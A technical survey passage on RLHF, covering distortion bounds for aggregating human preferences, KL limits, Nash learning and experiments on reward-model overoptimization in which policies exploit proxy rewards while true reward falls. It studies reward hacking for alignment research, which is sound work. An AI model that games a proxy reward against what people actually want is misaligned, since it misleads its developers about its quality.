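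Zhang and colleagues extend the case for stronger penalties to heavy tails, using the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and at $\alpha=2$ it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. A fixed Rényi budget provably limits the average proxy reward if the probability of a reward more than $t$ from its average falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. This condition allows many heavy tails, but not power laws. The theorem applies to any reward with such tails, so a new aggregation rule affects the bound only if it changes the tails. The theorem does not show that the true reward improves.

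The usual penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the reference policy's at each step. When an agent takes many steps, small differences in these choices can add up and lead it into situations that the reference policy almost never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on individual choices can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general. Their guarantee uses a penalty that compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response. A better aggregation rule would not remove this difficulty, which comes from small differences adding up over many steps.

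*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to maximize it safely with no penalty. The bound is the product of two factors. The first is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is $1/a$, where $a$ is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. For example, if the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where optimizing an arbitrary reward yields about 0.001, the first factor is about 4 bits. If $a$ is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, and a pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit.

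The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about another. This is a strong assumption, because reward models depend on generalizing between similar responses. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the requirement can still be enormous. The bound would still hold under a different aggregation rule, because no rule can extract more information about the true reward than the votes contain.

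They also prove that limited optimization can make a poor proxy useful. However few bits of information the designers can supply, some proxy and some positive optimization strength give a better result than the best policy chosen with no information. This holds as long as the policies that look equally good at the outset sometimes differ in true reward. The theorem does not identify the proxy or the strength.

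## Welfare guarantees with and without a KL limit

A KL limit can make a policy worse even when voters make no systematic mistakes and have compared every response, and the data are unlimited. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows this by analyzing the same aggregation methods with and without the limit.

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response to a prompt, and users may disagree completely. Each votes according to a personal Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness $\eta$. The true reward is the average utility $U(y)$ across users. A training method sees only the votes and must choose a policy $\hat\pi$ from a set $\Pi$. Without a limit, $\Pi$ contains every policy. With one, it contains the policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Distortion is the worst case, over all populations of users, of the ratio

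$$\frac{\max_{\pi\in\Pi}U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)}.$$

A distortion of 5 means that the method always delivers at least a fifth of the best average utility available within the limit.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$ | can grow exponentially in $\eta$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
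| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about $\eta/2$ | at least about $\eta/2$ |

These bounds assume that developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently. Direct preference optimization is equivalent to RLHF in this model, so it has the same distortion.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Votes contain limited information about how much people care. Take $\eta=10$, and suppose 4.8% of users value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value $a$ at 0 and each of the other responses at 0.01. The small group almost always votes for $a$, while the large group votes against it only 52.5% of the time because a utility gap of 0.01 barely affects their votes. As a result, every pair of responses splits the vote evenly, even though the average utility of $a$ is 0.048, five times that of any other response. If there are many responses, a method that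 has only these tied votes as data will find $a$ only by luck.

In general, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when each user supplies one comparison. This is a modest loss at realistic values of $\eta$. If people choose a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time, then $\eta\approx4.6$ and $D\approx2.34$.

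More votes per person could help, since a method could then look for patterns within each user's choices. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of user types in the population. But the lower bound still applies to the large class of methods that give at most an even share of the probability to a response that loses every majority contest. To see why, suppose the large group's utilities rise slightly above 0.01. Response $a$ then narrowly loses every contest, although it is still almost five times as good as the rest. If the large group also had slight preferences among the other responses, pairwise majority consistency (PMC) would require the reward to rank $a$ last.

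### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this lower bound. This method skips the reward and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat.

The idea comes from a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which chooses a probability distribution over candidates. A distribution is a maximal lottery if a random voter, comparing a candidate drawn from it with one drawn from any rival distribution, prefers the first at least half the time. When one candidate beats all the others by majority, the lottery always picks that candidate. When there is no such candidate because majorities form a cycle, the lottery randomizes among several. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ by 60 to 40, $b$ beats $c$ by 70 to 30, and $c$ beats $a$ by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery picks $a$ 57% of the time, $b$ 14% and $c$ 29%, and each candidate wins half its comparisons against this mixture.

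Nash learning applies the same idea to policies. It treats two policies as players in a game, where the winner is the one whose response people prefer. Training moves towards an equilibrium, often by having a policy compete against earlier versions of itself. A KL limit, if there is one, applies to both players. An equilibrium exists because the game is symmetric and zero-sum and the set of allowed policies is closed and convex.

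The welfare guarantee follows from a bound on how votes relate to utilities. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$,

$$P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(y)-k\,U(y'),\qquad k=\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12.$$

The logistic curve is steepest at a utility gap of 0, where its slope is $\eta/4$, and its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1 is $k$. The ratio of the two slopes is $D(\eta)$, so the loss comes entirely from the curve flattening as the gap grows.

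Now let the Nash policy $\hat\pi$ face the policy $\pi_{\text{best}}$ that has the highest average utility within the limit. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any allowed rival, so averaging the bound over both policies' responses gives

$$0\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(\hat\pi)-k\,U(\pi_{\text{best}}),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{U(\pi_{\text{best}})}{U(\hat\pi)}\le D(\eta).$$

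The proof does not depend on the size of the KL limit, the reference policy or how often each pair appears in the data. It also works for a limit on chi-squared divergence.

With a KL penalty instead of a hard limit, the guarantee compares the Nash policy with every policy that diverges no further from the reference policy than it does. A heavy penalty makes this guarantee easy to satisfy because it keeps the Nash policy close to the reference policy, which leaves few policies to compare it with. If the two are identical, the Nash policy is compared only with itself, and the guarantee holds even if the reference policy is terrible. Halpern and colleagues also note that exact duplicates of a response do not affect maximal lotteries, but near-duplicates can, however close they are. This is a practical weakness when the responses are generated text.

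### RLHF without a limit

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, which is the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues bound the loss by applying the inequality above twice. The Borda winner beats a random comparison response at least half the time, so its utility cannot be much lower than the average utility of the comparison responses. The highest-utility response has no higher Borda score than the winner, which limits its advantage over that average. Each step contributes a factor of at most $D(\eta)$, so the distortion is at most $D(\eta)^2$, about 25 at $\eta=10$.

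The second factor is mostly an artifact of the proof. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lower the bound to $2D(\eta)$, about 10 at $\eta=10$. They assume that voters submit complete, noisy rankings, which weight all pairs equally. But their bound does not depend on the number of responses, so it can also cover uneven comparison frequencies by representing a common response as several copies. RLHF's distortion is known to reach about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, so the bound cannot be lowered much further.

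The same upper bound holds for Copeland's rule, which results when labs keep only the majority's choice on each pair, and its distortion can also reach about $\eta$. Rules that use only each voter's first choice do much worse. If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$ when there are enough candidates, because similar candidates split their supporters. None of these results includes a KL limit.

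### A limit that leaves only badly ranked options

RLHF's welfare guarantee depends on the policy being able to choose the Borda winner. A KL limit can rule out that response, in which case the ranking of the remaining responses matters.

A three-response version of Gölz and colleagues' example shows the problem at $\eta=10$. In it, 0.02% of users like only $b$, while everyone else strongly likes $c$ and slightly likes $a$.

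| Response | Utility for 0.02% of users | Utility for 99.98% of users | Average utility | Wins against $c$ | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09998 | 0.0223% | −8.372 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0245% | −8.345 |
| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 0.9998 | | 0 |

$a$ wins 73% of the votes against $b$. Both nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ does slightly better because minority voters almost always choose $b$ over $c$, while they are indifferent between $a$ and $c$. Their few votes make a difference because hardly anyone in the majority votes for $a$ or $b$ over $c$.

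Suppose that $c$ appears in the comparison data 30,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$. Nearly all the evidence about $a$ and $b$ then comes from comparisons with $c$, and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks $b$ above $a$. The contest between $a$ and $b$ is too rare to change this. (Any ratio above about 21,000 gives the same order.)

Without a KL limit, this mistake is harmless. RLHF picks $c$, which has the highest reward and is also the best response. But suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between $a$ and $b$ and never produces $c$. Then no policy with a finite KL divergence from it can produce $c$, while always producing $a$ or always producing $b$ gives a divergence of $\log 2$ nats. With a limit of $\log 2$, RLHF always picks $b$, which yields an average utility of 0.0002. Always picking $a$ would yield 500 times as much. Nash learning picks $a$ because it beats $b$, the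 only other response available.

The full proof gives the minority a share of $10/(10+e^{\eta})$, roughly $10e^{-\eta}$, and allows 1 nat of KL divergence so that the policy can still reach $b$ when $c$ has a tiny positive probability. (The paper's shorter sketch gives the share as order $e^{\eta}$, which is a misprint, since no share can exceed 1.) The ratio of the utilities of $a$ and $b$ is then about $e^{\eta}/(10\eta)$, which is 220 at $\eta=10$ and about 2.4 million at $\eta=20$.

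This reward trivially satisfies Pareto optimality (PO), because there is no pair of responses for which every user strictly prefers the same one. The reward violates PMC, because majorities rank the responses $c, a, b$ and the reward ranks them $c, b, a$. A reward that satisfied PMC, the stronger axiom, would rank $a$ above $b$, and the same KL limit would then lead to the better of the two available responses.

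### How extreme the example is

The 500-fold loss is unlikely in practice because it requires the reference policy to almost never produce response $c$, even though $c$ dominates the comparisons. If the reference policy produced $c$ once in a billion responses, a policy that maximized the fitted reward within $\log 2$ nats would use the KL allowance to raise the share of $c$ to about 4%, because $c$ has by far the highest reward. It would achieve about 80% of the best available utility. Even at a reference probability of $10^{-100}$, it would achieve about 36%. A hundredfold loss requires a reference probability of about $10^{-670}$.

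The fitted rewards of $a$ and $b$ also differ by only 0.026, so RLHF strongly favors $b$ only if the optimization is very strong. With a KL penalty and $c$ excluded, the policy picks $b$ 57% of the time at $\beta=10$ and 93% at $\beta=100$. The ranking mistake also requires an enormous dataset to appear reliably, because with these frequencies $a$ beats $c$ about once in 67 million comparisons.

A ratio can also make a small loss look large. The utilities of $a$ and $b$ differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the general proof, the majority's utility for $a$ is only $1/\eta$, so as $\eta$ grows, the ratio becomes very large while the absolute loss shrinks. The ratio also depends on the zero point of each user's utility scale, which the votes do not determine.

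Gölz and colleagues point out that their example relies on a large difference between the comparison data and the reference policy. They leave open how RLHF performs when the comparisons come from the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for a version of RLHF that clips the learned rewards. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order $\eta B$, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is of order $\eta$, which is optimal up to a constant.

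This fits the three-response example, where $B$ is about 21 if the reference probability of $c$ is one in a billion, but about 1,500 in the case with a hundredfold loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle, and its lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The exponential bound therefore reflects where the comparisons come from more than a flaw in RLHF itself. A lab that collects comparisons of its own reference policy's responses is close to the favorable case, while one that reuses public comparisons of other models' responses may be further from it. Matching the distribution of compared responses to the reference policy does not help with harmful responses that are too rare for people to have compared, because the analysis assumes that the method knows the vote shares for every pair.

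### Comparison pairs that are not independent

RLHF can do still worse when the choice of one response in a comparison affects the choice of the other. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper bound at any fixed $\eta$. The policy in their proof can choose any response, so a KL limit is not the cause.

The construction is a chain of responses in which each is slightly worse than the last but wins a majority of the votes against it. The users form three equal groups. At each step, the group that likes the current response most has its utility reduced to zero, and the other two groups each gain a little less than half of what that group lost. At $\eta=10$ the chain begins as follows.

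| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.315 |
| $y_3$ | 0.191 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.285 |
| $y_4$ | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0 | 0.246 |

Response $y_2$ wins about 55% of the votes against $y_1$, because two groups gain from the change and the third group's larger loss still counts as at most one vote per person. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbors in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step, and RLHF chooses the last response. The average utility falls towards zero as the chain gets longer.

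PMC would not prevent this, because a majority prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, so the majority preferences form a cycle and the axiom does not apply. PO would rule it out if the chain were long enough. Once the average utility drops below 1/9, no group's utility can reach 1/3, so every user values $y_1$ more than the latest response, but the reward ranks $y_1$ last. The earlier proof that unrestricted Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies PO does not apply here, because it assumes that all responses are compared against the same mix of responses. Nash learning keeps its guarantee as long as every pair has some chance of being compared.

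Uneven matching of this kind happens in practice. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that the resulting ranking may be very sensitive to which models the leaderboard pairs, but they do not measure the size of this effect.

### When the KL reference decides whose preferences count

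Policy optimization can itself combine people's preferences, whereas in the methods discussed so far, the votes first determine a reward or a table of win rates. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies several agents that each train a model on private preference data and can see one another's current policies. This setting can arise when institutions train models together without sharing their data.

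In each round, an agent reweights a reference policy towards responses that do well against some opponent. The reference can be the agent's own fixed checkpoint or an average of the policies it observes, recomputed every round. The opponent can be fixed or an average of current policies. The choice of reference and opponent determines how the agents' preferences combine.

Vojnović illustrates this with three agents and three responses. Agent 1 gives the responses $y_0, y_1, y_2$ rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3. Agents 2 and 3 each give them 0, 1 and 0.5. The agents' influences, which are their long-run shares of the network's attention, are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8.

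| Reference | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| own checkpoint | fixed | each agent follows its own reward |
| average of current policies | fixed | all agents converge on $y_0$ |
| own checkpoint | average of current policies | the agents settle on different mixtures |
| average of current policies | average of current policies | all agents converge on $y_1$ |

With a shared reference and a fixed opponent, the agents converge on the response with the largest weighted sum of rewards. Agent 1 contributes $0.25\times6=1.5$ to $y_0$, and the other two together contribute $0.75\times1=0.75$ to $y_1$, so $y_0$ wins even though two of the three agents rank it last. If the opponent is also shared, only the probability of winning a comparison matters. Agent 1's probability of preferring $y_0$ exceeds an even split by at most 0.5, or $0.25\times0.5=0.125$ after weighting. The other two prefer $y_1$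 with probability 0.73, which exceeds an even split by 0.23, or $0.75\times0.23\approx0.17$ after weighting, so $y_1$ wins. Vojnović proves more generally that when both the reference and the opponent are shared, the network's combined policy, averaged over rounds, is approximately a maximal lottery of the weighted votes.

With a single agent, the average of current policies is that agent's own policy, so only the choice of opponent matters. Ordinary RLHF uses a fixed opponent, and Nash learning uses the agent's current policy as the opponent.

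With a shared reference, an agent's weight in the combined rule is its influence multiplied by its optimization strength $\beta$. Weakening one agent's KL penalty gives that agent's preferences more weight in everyone's final policy. An agent with a faulty or manipulated reward model also shifts the outcome in proportion to its influence, so one widely observed agent can determine the result no matter how many others take part. Requiring every agent's reward to satisfy PO and PMC would not change these weights, because they depend on the network and the KL penalties.

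## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Developers cannot work out from worst-case bounds how much true reward an ordinary training run will lose. To measure the loss, they need a true reward they can compute for every response, and collecting that many human ratings is too expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, and later studies have copied their design.

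### The gold-reward design and the 2022 curves

An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the reference policy and record which one the gold model prefers.
2. Train a smaller proxy reward model on these labels.
3. Optimize against the proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.
4. Score the resulting responses with both models as optimization proceeds.

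Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the team held back 10% of them for validation. The labels contain no noise, because the response with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the reference policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

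The typical result is that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward rises, peaks and falls. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the optimization method and on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms rather than deriving them. The second formula cannot hold near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

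To see how to read the curves, take invented coefficients of $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-n, and $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 100 | | | 0.39 |

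The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)=2$, or 4 nats, and the gain falls to zero by 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$, at about 20 nats, with a gold reward of 0.90. By 100 nats, the gold reward has fallen by more than half.

Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n in the real experiments, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the last step produced. Some of the movement away from the reference policy may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Plots of gold reward against proxy reward look much more alike for the two methods.

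Kwa and colleagues' positive result implies that there would be no downturn if the gold reward and the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the downturn is distribution shift. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

### Larger proxies, more data and a KL penalty

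Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed about the same across proxy sizes, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Since the peak depends on $e^{a/b}$, a modest change in $b$ moves it substantially. If a larger proxy lowered $b$ from 0.20 to 0.15 in the example above, the peak would move from 20 nats to 106, and the gold reward there would rise from 0.90 to 1.55.

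Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although the coefficients followed a less clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no more gold reward than one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave substantially more.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

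The most awkward result for standard practice is that the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several penalty weights and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Runs with a penalty did have a higher proxy reward at a given divergence. The theory predicts this, because the closed-form policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence, but it offers no such guarantee for the true reward.

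The penalty is still useful, since stopping in time is valuable. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. They used proximal policy optimization, which already limits how far the policy moves in each update, so even the runs without an explicit penalty were somewhat constrained.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) overoptimize even though they train the policy directly on the comparisons and have no separate reward model to exploit.

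They tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. If $u$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, DPO minimizes $\log(1+e^{-u})$, IPO minimizes $(u-1)^2$, and SLiC minimizes $\max(0,1-u)$. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, at seven penalty strengths. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

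For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fits about as well, so these data are not enough to distinguish the two formulas.

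Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to an underconstrained training objective. The loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it does not determine how much probability the policy gives to each of the others. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Adding a length penalty to counter DPO's known tendency toward long responses changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

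This evidence is a little harder to interpret than evidence from a gold model. People supplied the comparisons and GPT-4 judged the results, so part of any shortfall may come from differences between human and GPT-4 judgments.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. The best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

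$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats.

The formula comes from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $s$. A given prompt makes a random share $p$ of all responses suitable, and the reference policy picks among these without regard to reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then gain more than

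$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from the KL budget follows from a standard inequality, which shows that the gain is at most $K/t+ts^2/2$ for any positive $t$. Choosing $t=\sqrt{2K}/s$ gives $s\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from the data follows from the number of responses compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The best possible result is therefore the highest reward among those $2pM$ responses, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

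Within this model, no rule for aggregating the comparisons into a reward can beat this bound. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound when $K$ and the amount of relevant data are both large.

They then used real models to test the predicted effect of training data. The gold model was a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the training data from 600 comparisons on 2 prompts to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They repeated the test with the same responses reweighted by $e^{\beta r}$ instead, which approximates the closed-form policy.

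With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a fit based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. The figure was 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but are less decisive between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies but could not separate the two forms for the smallest, where $\log M$ fit slightly better once the labels were noisy. Each fit uses only ten points. Because every prompt had 300 comparisons, the experiment does not show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would help as much as new prompts.

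The practical advice for developers is to let the KL budget grow like $\log(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. Nobody has measured $p$ for a real system, so developers can use the law to adjust a budget that already works but not to choose an initial one. The law also implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41%.

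Early in optimization, the new law agrees with the 2022 curves that gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt K$. Past the data limit, the new formula is flat while the 2022 curves turn down. These results are compatible because the formula gives the best gain that any policy could achieve, and a policy that keeps optimizing a flawed proxy can do much worse. For best-of-n, the two also fit together if more data leaves $a$ unchanged and shrinks $b$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log M}$. The peak gold reward $a^2/(4b)$ then grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the KL divergence at the peak grows as $\log M$.

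The two studies are harder to reconcile on reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that it needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak, so a budget of $\log(pM)$ nats that suits best-of-n could stop reinforcement learning too early. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, and they leave that test and the use of human labels to future work. The two studies also differ on small datasets. The 2022 proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, whereas the 2026 fits start at 600. Newer pretrained models may need less data, but neither study tests this.

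### Training in repeated rounds

The 2026 bound assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. In practice, many labs collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. This directs comparisons towards responses that optimization has made common, where the old reward model is least reliable.

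Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for this from their reinforcement learning curve. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the distances add up, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same. The final gold reward is then higher than after a single round by

$$b\,d\,\log k.$$

With the invented coefficients used earlier, one round that ends at 100 nats gives a gold reward of 0.39, while four shorter rounds covering the same distance give 3.17. The four rounds do better because each one stops before the proxy fails, and the proxy is then replaced.

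Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies 70 or 160 million, and their policy 410 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and they repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

Repeated rounds helped a lot. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below the reference level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence for every way of combining the data, as long as each round restarted from the reference policy. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave a smaller improvement but required less training.

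The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence.

The policy's starting point in each round matters as much as the data. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover once they had overoptimized, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold reward never rose above zero. Policies that started from a point between the previous round's starting and final parameters improved steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

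Continuing from the last policy, as the 2022 formula describes, did badly here. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, which is unlikely once a policy has overoptimized. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 training steps in every round with a very weak penalty, so a policy could go well past its peak before the new reward model was introduced. Developers would probably do better to refresh the reward model before the policy deteriorates.

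### Reward ensembles

Another remedy is to train several proxies and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxies and more data reduce the problem, but that scaling up is not always feasible because proxies usually start from language models that are expensive to pretrain. An ensemble can help if its members agree on familiar responses and make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

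In the earlier four-response example, the result depends on how reward models are combined. The rare and harmful response D has a proxy reward of 8, while the ordinary response A has a reward of 2. Suppose a second reward model gives the other responses the same scores but gives D a score of −2. Averaging the two models gives D a score of 3, which cuts its share at $\beta=1$ from 45% to 0.6%. But D still has the highest score, and it becomes more likely than A once $\beta$ exceeds about 5.7. Taking the lower of the two scores for each response, known as worst-case optimization, ranks D last.

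Wolf and colleagues report that averaging brought only limited improvement in the 2023 study, and they describe ensembles that combine scores more cautiously as promising. In their own experiments, they combined the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the models' parameters was better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, both averaging and worst-case optimization improved considerably and came close to pooling all the comparisons. Training with an ensemble also requires running every member, which takes time and memory.

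Ensembles cannot fix a mistake that all their members share. If both reward models in the example had learned to count details, both would give D a high score. Gao and colleagues raise a related concern about the gold-reward design. Reward models tend to make correlated errors, so a proxy may match its gold model more closely than it would match human judgments, and the measured gap could be too small.

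### One gold reward leaves nothing to aggregate

When a single gold model labels every pair, all the comparisons in effect come from one voter. Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) then both require the proxy to order the compared responses as the gold model does. The Borda order also matches the gold order if the comparisons are complete. Noise reversed about a third of Aouad and colleagues' labels, but because it follows the Bradley–Terry model, the majority and Borda orders still match the gold order with enough votes.

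The gold-model experiments isolate the effect of optimization. They show that overoptimization can occur even when voters agree and every reasonable aggregation rule has the same target. They cannot show how much a different rule would help when people disagree. They also don't show that a proxy that ranked every compared pair correctly would fail, since a fitted proxy gets some of those pairs wrong. Gao and colleagues add that the gold labels are correct by definition, so the experiments leave out every case in which human labels differ from what people actually want.

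The three losses that Rafailov and colleagues compared all meet the conditions of Ge and colleagues' theorem, so none of them guarantees PO or PMC for a linear reward. Yet IPO overoptimized less than the other two. This is a small hint that a loss can affect overoptimization through something other than whether it guarantees these axioms.

### Experiments that change the aggregation rule

Some experiments do vary the aggregation rule, but most stop before they train a policy. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design new loss functions meant to reproduce particular voting rules. One aims at the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. For a vote $v$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a score difference $\Delta$, the loss is

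$$\sigma(-v\Delta/\tau).$$

As the temperature $\tau$ shrinks, this becomes 1 for every vote that the scores contradict and 0 for every other vote.

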